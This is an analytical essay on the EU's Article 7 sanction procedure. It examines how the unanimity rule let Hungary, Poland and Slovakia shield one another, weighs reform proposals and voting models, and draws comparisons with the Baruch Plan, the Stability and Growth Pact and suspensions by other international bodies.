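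Both men acted as the argument predicts, but neither episode proves that the veto was the reason. Duda might have signed the laws under any voting rule, since control of the courts mattered a lot to his allies, and a minister has good reason to belittle a procedure against his own government. Only weeks before the minister spoke, the Polish parliament had reinstated the retired Supreme Court judges on the orders of the Court of Justice, so the government did give way to a different kind of pressure.

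When the EU was preparing a new sanctions mechanism for rule-of-law breaches, the Polish foreign minister objected that the treaties already contained one in Article 7. Verfassungsblog's *From Warsaw with Love* pointed out that Poland and Hungary could each veto the use of that mechanism against the other. If the other governments had accepted his reasoning, the existence of Article 7 would have kept them from creating a penalty they could impose.

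Hungary lost Poland's protection when Donald Tusk took office in December 2023, but Slovakia soon took Poland's place. Zsiros reports in *No majority among EU countries to sanction Hungary over rule of law* that in January 2024 the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, said that while he was in office he would never let a country be punished for standing up for its sovereignty. In February 2026 an article in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, *„Asul din mâneca lui Orbán*, still described Fico as the ace up Orbán's sleeve. It also reported that the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, rejected calls to take away Hungary's vote, so Fico was not the only obstacle.

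Nobody ever tested these promises, and Orbán's conduct gives some reason to doubt that they were unconditional. The EU lawyer Lucia Serena Rossi observed in Verfassungsblog that his government regularly withdrew its foreign policy vetoes in return for concessions. The other governments might have persuaded Hungary to drop a veto on Poland in the same way, though they would have had to make concessions to one government accused of breaching the EU's values in order to punish another.

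### Whether the warning loses its force too

Some sceptics concluded from the promises that the EU should not issue a warning unless it could see a way to impose the sanction. Scheppele and Pech rejected this in 2018, although Scheppele had argued two years earlier that without sanctions Poland could ignore the Commission. They pointed out that one stage need not lead straight to the next. A government's response to a warning could help the Commission decide whether to bring wider lawsuits or to make EU funds conditional on respect for the EU's values. They also feared that, without a warning, the two governments would conclude that the rest of Europe saw no cause for concern.

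Their reply gives the warning force by connecting it to other penalties, but it doesn't restore the threat of suspension. A government that expects neither lawsuits nor the loss of money would have as little reason to listen as before. A warning's force therefore depends on what the EU can do without a unanimous vote. The EU later withheld funds over attacks on the courts, but it could not yet do so in 2016, when Scheppele wrote that Poland could thumb its nose at the Commission.

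### Opening both cases together

Scheppele thought there was a way around the veto. Europaeus Law's *Kim Scheppele in Politico* (2016) shows that she argued this publicly within four days of Orbán's announcement, and she set out the full plan that October. The Council would issue warnings to both Hungary and Poland. A warning takes four fifths of the votes, so neither government could block the other's. If the European Council then considered whether either state was in breach, neither would vote. She reasoned that a state has no vote in its own case, and that letting a government vote on another's breach after receiving a warning for the same thing would make a mockery of European values.

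Scheppele believed that the treaty did not exclude the accused state from the vote and that everyone merely assumed it did. A reader, Manuel Müller, pointed out in the comments below her article that Article 354 expressly excludes it. This weakens her case, because an unwritten principle against judging one's own cause might extend to a second state, but the written rule takes the vote only from "the Member State in question". Müller liked the purpose of her idea but found it hard to base on the treaty's wording, and another reader, Gábor Halmai, agreed.

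Kochenov has nevertheless defended two ways to stop two states from protecting each other. Under one, the European Council would examine both states together, and neither could vote on either case. Under the other, a state subject to the warning procedure would lose its vote in every Article 7 case, even if the cases did not coincide. He relies on the principle that judges should read a treaty so that its provisions work. He argues that a reading that lets two offenders protect each other would deprive the unanimity requirement of any useful effect.

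One legal objection is that the drafters wrote "one or more Member States" elsewhere in the treaties when they meant to include several, but not here. Another is that EU law requires penalties to have a clear basis, so an accused state could expect the benefit of any doubt.

Examining both states together raises a problem of equal treatment. A government accused alone would keep its ally's vote, while one accused of the same conduct alongside its ally would lose it, so the outcome would depend on the timing of the cases. The treaty obliges the Union to respect the equality of its member states, and this difference would be difficult to justify when the purpose of the joint hearing was to remove a friendly vote.

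Automatic exclusion has a different defect, because it turns a warning into a penalty. Ministers who voted for a warning would not have known that they were also taking away a government's vote. It would also punish that government for how others expect it to vote, when it might still abstain or even support the finding.

The Court of Justice could settle who may vote, since that question is procedural and falls within its limited power of review. But it could rule only after the European Council had adopted a finding based on the disputed reading and the accused state had sued. Governments would therefore have to take the political risk before the Court ruled, even though the wording of the treaty counts against their reading.

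Recent history also counts against the plan. Both procedures were open at once for more than five years, but the governments never voted on either. By the time Poland's case closed, Hungary's protector was Slovakia, which faced no Article 7 case. Opening cases jointly doesn't remove the veto of an ally that faces no case, unless the other governments are prepared to open one against it too.

### Proposals to change the threshold

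Other reformers want to amend the article. The Group of Twelve (2023), a Franco-German panel of experts, reported in September 2023, when the EU was preparing to admit up to ten more countries. It criticized Article 7 because the threshold for a finding was far too high and the Council had no obligation to act on a proposal. It recommended replacing unanimity in the European Council with a four-fifths majority, currently 21 of 26 states, and giving both the Council and the European Council six months to take a position.

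The group also proposed that sanctions begin automatically if the Council had done nothing five years after the original proposal and the breaches continued. The sanctions would increase after ten years. The Court of Justice would settle any dispute over whether the breaches persisted. Under this rule, sanctions could have begun against Poland in December 2022 and against Hungary in September 2023, the month the group reported.

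The European Parliament (2023) went further in treaty amendments that it adopted that November by 291 votes to 274, with 44 abstentions. The amendments would have the Court of Justice, instead of the heads of government, decide whether a serious and persistent breach existed. The Council could refer a case to the Court by qualified majority, and the Parliament could request a referral by a majority of all its members. If the Court found a breach, the Council would have to adopt measures within six months. These could include cutting off EU funds or taking away the state's turn in the Council presidency.

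| Decision | Present rule | Group of Twelve | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 21 of 26 governments, no deadline | 21 of 26, within six months | Qualified majority, within six months |
| Finding of breach | No vote against among 26, no deadline | 21 of 26, within six months | Qualified majority to refer the case within six months, then a ruling by the Court |
| Suspension | 19 of 26 with 65% of the population, no deadline | Majority unchanged, but automatic sanctions after five years of inaction | Qualified majority, within six months |

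If the qualified majority in the Parliament's amendment were the one that Article 354 now prescribes for a suspension, 19 governments with 65 per cent of the population could send a case to the Court. In the model of independent governments, the chance that at least 19 would be willing is over 99 per cent, ignoring the population requirement. The outcome would then depend mainly on the evidence before the judges, and an ally's promise would offer little protection. The Council could still decline to refer a case, because the amendment provides only that it "may" do so.

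The Group of Twelve's plan would keep the decision with politicians and let reluctant governments block a finding by abstaining, as they can already block a warning. A lower threshold also helps only if enough governments are willing to use it. In May 2025 an EU diplomat told Zsiros that there was no clear majority for reprimanding or sanctioning Hungary.

Two proposals from 2025 leave the threshold unchanged. Rossi suggested that after a finding of breach, the Council could suspend Hungary's vote only on particular matters, such as foreign policy sanctions, and could even decide this case by case. She hoped governments would agree on a finding more readily if the penalty was modest. In terms of the credibility condition, she would accept a lower C to raise p. This might persuade hesitant governments, but Fico had promised to oppose any punishment.

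Sophie Wilmès (2025) proposed an annual "Rule of Law Semester", which the Parliament endorsed that November. EU institutions would check at fixed points in the year whether each government had followed the Commission's recommendations, and failure to do so could trigger one of several existing instruments, including Article 7. Governments would find it harder to leave a case unresolved, but a finding of breach would still need unanimity.

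### Why unanimity protects itself

Treaty changes need the agreement of all 27 member states, as Brussels Signal's *French and German backed report calls for EU to drop unanimity* (2023) notes. A finding of breach under Article 7 needs only 26, because the accused state cannot vote on it, but that state can still vote on any amendment to the article. Each member joined the EU by treaty and accepted its power to punish members on the terms written there, so the others cannot make punishment easier without that member's consent.

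The simplified procedure for moving decisions to qualified majority voting does not cover Article 7. Where it does apply, governments must agree unanimously to use it. Agence Europe's *MEPs advocate gradual extension of qualified majority voting* reports that MEPs hoped to remove this requirement by revising the treaties.

That leaves the ordinary procedure. A simple majority of the European Council, fourteen governments, can call a convention to discuss amendments. Daniel Freund (2023), one of the MEPs responsible for the Parliament's text, hoped for that decision in the spring of 2024. But the governments must then agree on the changes by common accord, and every member state must ratify them, so any one government can block them.

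Article 7's voting rules were unchanged when the Parliament debated Hungary's case in November 2026. Orbán's defeat had removed one likely opponent of reform, but governments that expect to face the procedure one day and politicians who distrust Brussels still have reason to refuse. Cristian Terheș, an MEP from the European Conservatives and Reformists group, responded to the Group of Twelve's report by comparing the EU to the USSR. The Group of Twelve remarked that the governments had drafted Article 7 when nobody thought they would have to use it. They would probably need to feel that safe again to agree on a lower threshold, and few of them would then see an urgent need for one.

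## The case for keeping unanimity

Some governments would keep the veto even if the treaty were easy to change. Because the veto makes punishment difficult, it protects members from unfair punishment. States may also refuse to join a body, or may leave it, if others can outvote them on matters they consider vital. Defenders of unanimity also expect a penalty to carry more authority when every member supports it.

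### The charge of double standards

Fidesz and its allies accuse EU institutions of punishing right-wing governments for conduct they tolerate in others. In the European Parliament's debate of November 2026, Kinga Gál complained that Péter Magyar's government had designed measures to cripple the opposition and that the EU was celebrating them as a return to democracy. According to Origo, a Hungarian news site, she objected to retroactive limits on opposition politicians' right to stand for election, the removal of the country's president, and changes to the Constitutional Court. A constitutional amendment had ended the terms of four of the court's judges, including its president, Péter Polt, on 1 September. Gál also claimed that Brussels was now targeting the Czech government with the tools it had once used against Hungary and Poland.

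Commissioner McGrath and Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green MEP who handles the Hungarian case for the Parliament, welcomed the new government's reforms in the same debate. Csaba Dömötör, another Fidesz MEP, told the newspaper Magyar Nemzet that the debate on closing the case proved that the EU had only used its rule-of-law procedures to apply political pressure.

Both outlets supported Orbán's government, and the speakers have an obvious interest in discrediting the case, but some of their points deserve an answer. The Polish case began with a fight over seats on a constitutional court, and a new majority that removes constitutional judges early raises similar questions. Magyar's supporters can reply that Orbán's majority had chosen those judges, but Law and Justice also complained about judges its predecessors had chosen. The Commission was also inconsistent. It used its 2014 framework against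 Poland but not against Orbán's Hungary, and later closed the Polish case largely on the basis of promises.

A veto does little about this kind of unfairness. It can stop a partisan finding of breach, but Gál objects to the choice of which governments to accuse, and neither the Commission nor the Parliament needs unanimity to open a case. The unanimity rule would also let a single ally save Magyar's government from suspension if it committed a serious breach, just as Slovakia promised to save Orbán's.

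Agreement among all the other members does not guarantee fairness either. Kochenov considers the measures against Austria in 2000 unjustified, although all fourteen other governments took part in them.

### What a veto costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared the benefits and costs of a veto in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which Econlib publishes online. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they begin with the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against his wishes, which they call the external cost. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree. It reaches zero when everyone must agree, because nobody willingly accepts a decision that harms him if he can prevent it. The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. This rises with the number of people who must consent, and steeply towards the end, when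 each remaining person can hold out for a better bargain. The best rule minimises the sum:

total cost(k) = external cost(k) + decision cost(k)

Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want unanimity if bargaining took almost no time or effort. They add in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of deciding mattered.

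Losing the right to vote in the Council seriously harms a member state, so this reasoning supports a high threshold for suspension. But unanimity fully protects a member from harmful decisions by the others only if that member can cast the veto itself, and Article 7 doesn't let the accused state vote. The accused must rely on another member's veto, so an innocent state without allies is less safe than a guilty state with one.

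A four-fifths rule also protects an innocent state fairly well. If each of the 26 other governments independently had an even chance of voting to punish it, they would reach the 21 votes needed about once in 800 cases. The protection is weaker when most governments lean the same way. If each had a 70 per cent chance of voting to punish, the innocent state would be punished 16 per cent of the time under the four-fifths rule, but only about once in 10,000 cases under unanimity. Unanimity is therefore most useful against a widely shared prejudice, provided that at least one government doesn't share it.

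### When unanimous jurors convict the innocent

These figures rest on the assumption that the rule does not change how anyone votes. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) dropped that assumption and found that unanimity can lead juries to convict more innocent people.

In their model, all the jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and each has a private, imperfect impression of the evidence. Under unanimity, a juror's vote decides the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who believes the defendant is innocent should therefore consider what she would think if the other eleven had voted to convict. If they followed their own impressions, eleven people saw signs of guilt and only she saw signs of innocence. If each impression is right 80 per cent of the time, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, the odds of guilt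 are about a million to one. She concludes that she is probably mistaken and votes to convict.

The other jurors can reason the same way, so a vote to convict no longer reveals much about what a juror saw. Twelve people may convict a defendant whom several of them privately thought innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that this risk may increase with the size of the jury, and that juries may acquit many guilty defendants under a unanimity rule.

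We can apply the same reasoning to Article 7. Suppose half of all accused states are guilty, each government's impression is right 80 per cent of the time, and a government wants a finding of breach only if it is at least 90 per cent sure the state is guilty. A strategic government, like the juror, considers when its vote would change the outcome.

| Votes needed | How governments vote | Chance of a finding against an innocent state | Chance of a finding against a guilty state |
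|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | Each follows its own impression | Almost zero | 0.3% |
| All 26 | Strategically | 0.8% | 32% |
| 21 of 26 | Each follows its own impression | Almost zero | 58% |
| 21 of 26 | Strategically | 0.2% | 92% |

When states vote strategically, the four-fifths rule condemns fewer innocent states than unanimity does and catches almost three times as many guilty ones.

Real people follow this logic only in part. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six, and many participants did vote to convict under unanimity when their own information pointed to innocence. The groups' verdicts matched the theory less closely than the individual votes did. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the model to include discussion among jurors and mistrials. Both have equivalents under Article 7, since governments can discuss the evidence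 for years before voting, and a failed vote leaves the case open instead of acquitting the accused.

More fundamentally, unlike these jurors, governments do not all want a correct verdict, and an ally that has promised a veto will ignore the evidence. Article 7 is therefore unlikely to condemn innocent states in the way the model describes. But the model undermines the assumption that each additional vote required makes a wrongful conviction less likely.

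One alternative lets voters approve, oppose or veto a proposal, so that someone with doubts can vote against it without blocking it. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) describes theoretical work showing that some version of this rule is efficient for every problem the model covers, though the efficient version may require several vetoes to block a decision. Article 7 already lets doubtful governments abstain, but it does not require a majority in favour. In principle, a finding with one vote for it and 25 abstentions could pass as unanimous under the treaty, though it would carry little authority.

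### Members that can refuse to obey

The state enforces a jury's verdict whether or not the defendant cooperates, but most international bodies have no one to enforce their decisions. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) asked which voting rule works best when every member is free to ignore the result.

In the model, as Maggi and Morelli (2003) set it out in an earlier working paper, members vote again and again on joint measures that succeed only if everyone takes part. Each measure brings every member the same benefit, but some members find it cheap to carry out and others find that it costs more than it is worth. Nobody knows in advance which side they will be on. If an outside enforcer could compel the losers, some form of majority rule would usually be best, because the supporters' gains would outweigh the opponents' losses. Without an enforcer,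 an outvoted member obeys only if it expects cooperation to be worth more in future than disobedience is worth now:

L ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × U

Here L is what the member loses by obeying, U is the average benefit a member can expect per vote under the rule, and δ is the weight it gives to the next vote compared with this one. A member that disobeys loses all future cooperation.

Suppose a body has three members, each equally likely to support or oppose a measure. If the measure goes ahead, each supporter gains 5 and each opponent loses 4. When two votes are enough to pass it, the average benefit per member is 1.375 per measure, more than twice the 0.625 under unanimity. But a member who is outvoted will comply only if δ, the weight members place on future benefits, is at least 0.74. If opponents stood to lose 9 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 0.92. Below the threshold in each case,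 majority rule breaks down and unanimity is the best rule the three can sustain.

A compromise between majority rule and unanimity doesn't help in this model. Raising the threshold makes a member less likely to lose a vote, but a member that does lose has the same reason to disobey as it would under a simple majority. Only unanimity removes that reason, because no member has to carry out a measure it opposed. Members that would defy a simple majority would therefore also defy the four-fifths majority that the Group of Twelve recommended for a finding of breach.

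According to Maggi and Morelli, unanimity is more likely to be the best rule when governments are unstable, when the body makes few decisions, or when members often disagree. Some bodies may do best with unanimity for high-stakes questions and majority rule for the rest, much as the EU does. Payments to the losing side make majority rule easier to sustain. Some evidence supports parts of this. *Lit review of some international organisations* describes a study by Blake and Payton (2015) of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. They found unanimity more often in small bodies and in those concerned with security, and less demanding voting rules more often among similar states. These patterns suggest which bodies choose unanimity, but they don't show whether members would leave without it.

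Article 7 fits the model poorly. The Council can stop counting a state's vote without that state's help, whereas the model's joint measures fail if any member refuses to take part. A suspended government could still retaliate by withholding its budget contributions or ignoring EU law, but it would then face the Court of Justice and could lose EU money. The EU also makes decisions constantly, so a state would lose a lot by leaving. Every state that has joined since the Treaty of Amsterdam came into force accepted that the others could suspend its rights without giving it a vote, and none could be sure of having an ally to block the suspension.

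The participation argument is stronger for a new body with few members, no court and little to offer besides restraint. Maggi and Morelli suggest, though they have not worked this out formally, that if some members are much more powerful than others, it may be best to give vetoes only to the powerful. They reason that a powerful state has less to lose if cooperation collapses, so the others cannot punish it as severely. Some drafts of an AI treaty would give vetoes only to the United States and China.

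### The Baruch Plan

Some penalties also depend on members to carry them out. A country can evade an embargo if one other country keeps trading with it. A suspension of voting rights cannot be evaded this way, so the argument that a penalty needs everyone's support matters less for Article 7 than for controlling a dangerous technology, where one major power outside the system can defeat its purpose.

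The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch presented its plan on 14 June to the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working and penalties were in place, countries would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those they had. The penalties would apply to illegally possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the authority's plants, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence.

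The United Nations Charter allowed such penalties only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy and insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but one that seized an atomic plant on its territory might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Baruch thought this left too little time for a long debate about punishment.

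Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, says he wanted a convention banning atomic weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. He also refused any limit on the veto, and later rejected Baruch's proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

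Other delegations tried to steer the talks towards technical questions, where agreement seemed easier, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. In December, according to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*, Baruch gave Gromyko three days to agree. At the end of the month, the commission adopted a report containing the American proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan to limit the veto then had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it went no further.

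A body that could punish atomic violations over Soviet objections would have been of little use without the Soviet Union as a member. To that extent, the episode supports the view that powerful states will not join a body that can outvote them on vital matters. It is much weaker evidence that keeping the veto would have persuaded the Soviet Union to join, because the two sides disagreed about so much else.

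The Americans and the Soviets disagreed partly about the order of events. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until international control was working, while the Soviets wanted a ban before they would negotiate seriously about control. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that the Soviet Union was unwilling to give up its veto but justified its abstention on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

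Neither the Soviet nor the American government was ready to give up the atomic bomb. Stalin had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945. Papers from his archive, discussed in David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have abandoned his own bomb, and thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. American officials increasingly believed that their country could and should keep its monopoly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another ten or twenty years to catch up.

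Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They point to mistrust that had been growing since early 1945 and to conflicting interests around the world. They also believe that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. If they are right, a concession on the veto would probably not have saved the plan.

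It was also doubtful whether the plan's punishments could be enforced. *Time* objected that a country prepared to commit a major violation would probably refuse to accept punishment too, whatever it had signed. The Americans came close to admitting this in their final proposals. According to a contemporary report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the proposals banned any veto that would protect a wilful violator, but added that a grave violation might give other countries the right of self-defence. Without a veto, the members could have voted lawfully to punish the Soviet Union or the United States, but they might have had to go to war to enforce the decision.

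## The view that political will, not the voting rule, decides

The veto may have had little effect on the record of Article 7, just as it probably had little effect on the fate of the Baruch Plan. Some political scientists explain the record by the governments' motives instead. Taken to its conclusion, their argument is that most governments did not want to punish a fellow member and would have avoided it under any voting threshold. The main evidence is that nobody ever called the warning vote, which no single ally could block. In *Why does the European Right accommodate backsliding states?*, Herman, Hoerner and Lacey (2021) conclude that the EU had motives for inaction beyond a mere "lack of options".

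Governments have also rarely used their power to sue one another in the Court of Justice for breaking EU law, even though doing so requires no vote. Closa (2020), in *Institutional logics and the EU's limited sanctioning capacity under Article 7 TEU*, counts only six such lawsuits, two of which the governments withdrew.

The ministers also wrote the rules for Article 7 hearings, and those rules favour the accused government. *Article 7 TEU on the Agenda of the Council's Rotating Presidency* (Coman and Thinus, 2024) describes the format the Council adopted in July 2019. At a first hearing, the accused government may speak for up to an hour. Each of the other governments may ask two questions per issue, of up to two minutes each, and the accused has ten minutes to answer each one. The others can ask follow-up questions but cannot argue with the answers. The accused also speaks last, with no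 time limit. The treaty requires only that the Council hear the accused government, so ministers could have chosen a tougher format.

### Protection by party allies

Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP) from 2000 to 2021, and both sides gained. According to Closa, the twelve Fidesz seats helped the EPP stay ahead of the Social Democrats in the Parliament elected in 2014, by 221 seats to 191, and Fidesz members backed EPP candidates for senior posts. In July 2019 the Parliament elected Ursula von der Leyen president of the Commission with 383 votes, nine more than she needed. Fidesz and Poland's Law and Justice both claimed that their votes had been decisive, but nobody can check this because the ballot was secret. Fidesz, which the EPP had suspended that March, still received a vice-presidency of the Parliament and three committee vice-chairs.

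Herman and colleagues measured this protection in 24 recorded votes on EU values between 2011 and 2019. They excluded abstentions and used a model borrowed from survival analysis to estimate what affected EPP members' likelihood of voting in favour, allowing for growth in support over time. EPP members were markedly less likely to support a resolution if it targeted Hungary. A majority opposed six of the seven measures on Hungary but supported three of the four on Poland, whose governing party belonged to a smaller group.

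However, the EPP was far from united on values and Hungary. On a scale where 100 per cent means all members vote alike, it averaged 92.5 per cent across all subjects, but 67 per cent on the 24 votes about values and 59 per cent on those about Hungary. When the Parliament opened the Hungarian case in September 2018, 115 EPP members voted in favour, 56 voted against and 28 abstained.

The EPP's protection of Fidesz helps explain why the Parliament took eight years to act against Orbán's government, but it explains much less of what the Council did afterwards. The Council never voted on Poland either, although Law and Justice had no such protector in the Parliament. It also held no vote on Hungary in the five years between Fidesz's departure from the EPP and Orbán's defeat.

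### The target's vote and the fear of being next

Diplomats gave Coman and Thinus other reasons in twelve interviews in Brussels in late 2022. Ambassadors negotiate many laws at once and trade support between them, so a government that antagonises Hungary over Article 7 may lose its support on other laws. German diplomats feared that going further would disrupt all of the Council's work. A French diplomat said that Lithuania voted to hold hearings on Poland but asked no questions at them because of the diplomatic consequences.

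The risk of retaliation can be especially high in foreign policy. As Verfassungsblog points out, EU sanctions against Russia require unanimous agreement among governments. A government that receives a warning keeps its vote, so it can retaliate against the others by blocking such decisions.

The voting data are consistent with this motive. Herman and colleagues found that EPP members whose national party was in government were about a fifth less likely to support a resolution than those whose party was in opposition. They think governing parties wanted to stay on good terms with governments they had to work with in the Council.

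Governments also worry that they might be accused next. One of the diplomats in the 2022 interviews said that every member asks itself, "Could such a process affect my country?" Closa reports that Czechia, Croatia and Slovakia joined Hungary in opposing the first hearing on Poland in June 2018. Bulgaria abstained and called for solidarity, because it saw the case as the first in a series of attacks on central and eastern Europe. The three Baltic states made it known that they would vote against a warning. If they and the four opponents of the hearing had all voted against it, at most 20 of the 27 governments then entitled to vote would have supported the warning, two short of the 22 it needed.

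Closa cautiously calls his study a plausibility probe, meaning a first check on whether a theory fits a case. He infers the governments' motives largely from public statements and secondary sources. Also, a government could oppose a hearing without opposing a warning.

Herman and colleagues found a similar pattern among EPP members. Those from countries that scored higher on an index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, were more likely to support the resolutions. The estimated effect is nearly fourfold across the whole scale, but no two EU countries are that far apart. For two countries 0.3 apart, it would be about 1.5-fold. Fear of being next would explain this, but the researchers acknowledge that a weaker attachment to the values at stake would too.

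Some governments thought the EU had no business judging national constitutions, or sympathised with what Hungary and Poland were doing. Others believed that punishment would backfire, as they thought it had against Austria in 2000. Pech (2025) calls this belief an urban myth that made inaction, presented as "dialogue", the default. Frans Timmermans, the commissioner who later opened the Polish case, expressed a version of it in 2015, when he said the Austrian episode had weakened the EU's capacity to act.

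The number of willing governments grew. By late 2022, eleven governments had formed an informal group called the Rule of Law Friends, and Coman and Thinus's interviewees counted four more as supporters or recent recruits, making 15, well short of the 21 needed. On 27 May 2025, the day 20 governments signed the declaration against Hungary's anti-LGBT law, ministers held a hearing on Hungary but took no decision. Greens/EFA complained about this in *EU countries still shy away from taking away Orbán's voting rights* (2025).

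### Deficits and fines without unanimity

The Stability and Growth Pact, the EU's rules on public borrowing, offers a test of this view. Like Article 7, it moves from warnings to penalties, but none of its steps requires unanimity. If a government's yearly deficit exceeds 3 per cent of GDP, the Council can declare the deficit excessive and set a deadline for correcting it. If the government does too little, the Council can give it formal notice to take specific measures. As a last step, the Council can fine countries that use the euro.

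Finance ministers were reluctant even to issue warnings. In February 2002 the Commission wanted early warnings for Germany and Portugal, but the Council accepted promises from the two governments instead. By November 2003 France and Germany were both over the deficit limit, and the Commission recommended giving them notice. Giving notice required two thirds of the weighted votes of the other euro countries. France could vote on Germany's case and Germany on France's, much as Poland and Hungary could later have protected each other. But each held only ten of the 60 votes in the other's case, and blocking the notice took more than 20.

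Enough other governments took their side that on 25 November 2003 the recommendations failed to win the necessary majority, and the ministers adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the conclusions because the Council had departed from the treaty's procedure. But the Court could not make the ministers vote for the notice. Neither country was ever fined. Closa writes that the Council voted down fines in 2003, but the ministers had stopped the procedure one step earlier, before the Commission had proposed any.

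During the euro debt crisis, governments agreed to make fines harder to block. Under a regulation adopted in 2011, the Council first decides by an ordinary qualified majority that a euro country has failed to act on its deficit. The Commission must then recommend a fine, normally 0.2 per cent of GDP, which takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. The Commission may recommend a smaller fine, or none, if economic circumstances are exceptional or the government makes a reasoned request.

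On 12 July 2016 the Council decided that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The normal fines would have been about €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked the Commission for leniency, and on 27 July it recommended fines of zero, citing difficult economic conditions and the two countries' reforms. The Council accepted this in August. Ministers who opposed the fines never had to find a majority against them, because the Commission had already recommended cancelling them.

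By the end of 2025 the EU had not fined any country for an excessive deficit. It had imposed two fines under the 2011 regulation for misreporting figures, about €19 million on Spain in 2015 and about €27 million on Austria in 2018. Ministers approved both by an ordinary qualified majority. The fines were small and were for past bookkeeping by regional authorities, so ministers did not have to condemn a colleague's current policy. A 2024 reform reduced the fine for excessive deficits to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, partly in the hope that the EU would be more willing to impose a smaller one.

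The Council was tougher on Hungary, which does not use the euro. In March 2012 it suspended €495 million in development funds because of the country's deficit, but lifted the suspension in June, before it took effect.

The pact shows that governments can fail to punish one another even when no single member has a veto. But its lessons for Article 7 are limited. A fine makes a deficit worse, which gives ministers a reason for leniency that does not apply to suspending voting rights. France and Germany were also the two largest economies in the euro area, and few governments want to antagonize both.

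### How the last vote affects the first

A lack of will may itself be a result of the unanimity rule, if governments see little point in a warning that a later veto would leave without consequences. Suppose a government supports a warning only if

W + q × S > R

A government supports the warning if W + qS is greater than R, where W is the value it places on the warning itself, S is the value it places on a later suspension, q is the chance that the suspension will happen, and R is the harm from retaliation by the accused. Suppose W is 1, S is 5 and R is 2. If an ally of the accused is certain to veto the finding, q is zero and the government will not support the warning, because 1 is less than 2. If q is one half, W + qS rises to 3.5 and the government votes in favour. Its attitude to the accused is the same in both cases, but under unanimity it appears to lack political will.

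Some evidence suggests that expectations of this kind matter. Closa found that the Commission considers whether the Council will support it before opening a case, because an accused government could present the Commission's defeat as approval of its laws. Diplomats told Coman and Thinus that nobody had attempted the warning vote because the four-fifths majority was lacking. In these examples, people held back because they expected the warning itself to fail. Some diplomats added that a vote would neither solve the problems nor end the procedure, which is closer to the argument about the last step.

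The events of 2003 count against this argument, because ministers stopped short even though a two-thirds majority would have been enough at every later step. But the argument is supported by what happened in December 2022, when the Council froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funds under a separate regulation that protects the EU budget from breaches of the rule of law. The freeze needed only a qualified majority, so Hungary's allies could not block it alone. The governments were therefore willing to punish Hungary under a lower threshold, at least when their own taxpayers' money was at stake. But they still needed Hungary's vote on other matters. The Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion, and ministers agreed on the lower figure in the same round of negotiations in which Hungary dropped its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax.

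Separating the two explanations would require lowering the threshold for a finding of breach from unanimity to four fifths of the votes and leaving everything else the same. If ministers then began to vote on warnings, the veto had been holding them back, but if they still avoided the vote, the obstacle would be a lack of will. A long period in which an accused government had no protector would be almost as informative, but none has occurred under Article 7, since Slovakia replaced Poland as Hungary's protector within weeks. Researchers could still ask the diplomats involved how their governments would have voted on a warning if 21 votes had also been enough for a finding of breach.

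## Whether bodies with lower thresholds suspend members more often

Article 7's threshold has never been lowered, so the evidence comes from other international bodies with different voting rules, several of which have suspended or expelled members. The African Union, which can decide by a two-thirds majority, has done this much more often than the others. Three bodies have also done it under rules that required the agreement of every member except the accused, so unanimity doesn't make punishment impossible.

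| Body | Votes needed | Does the accused vote? | Governments deciding | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | No vote against in the Council | No | 14 in 1939 | Once: Soviet Union, 1939 |
| Mercosur | Consensus | No | 3 in 2012, 4 in 2017 | Twice: Paraguay, 2012; Venezuela, 2017 |
| OSCE | Consensus minus one | No | 51 in 1992 | Once: Yugoslavia, 1992 |
| EU | No vote against a finding of breach, then a qualified majority | No | 26 | Never |
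| Council of Europe | Two thirds of votes cast and a majority of members | Yes | 47 in 2022 | One state: Russia, suspended and then expelled in 2022 |
| Organization of American States | Two thirds of members | The rules do not exclude it | 34 active members in 2009 | Honduras, 2009; also Cuba's government in 1962, before the present rule |
| African Union | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds | No | 15 | About 20 between 2005 and 2025 |
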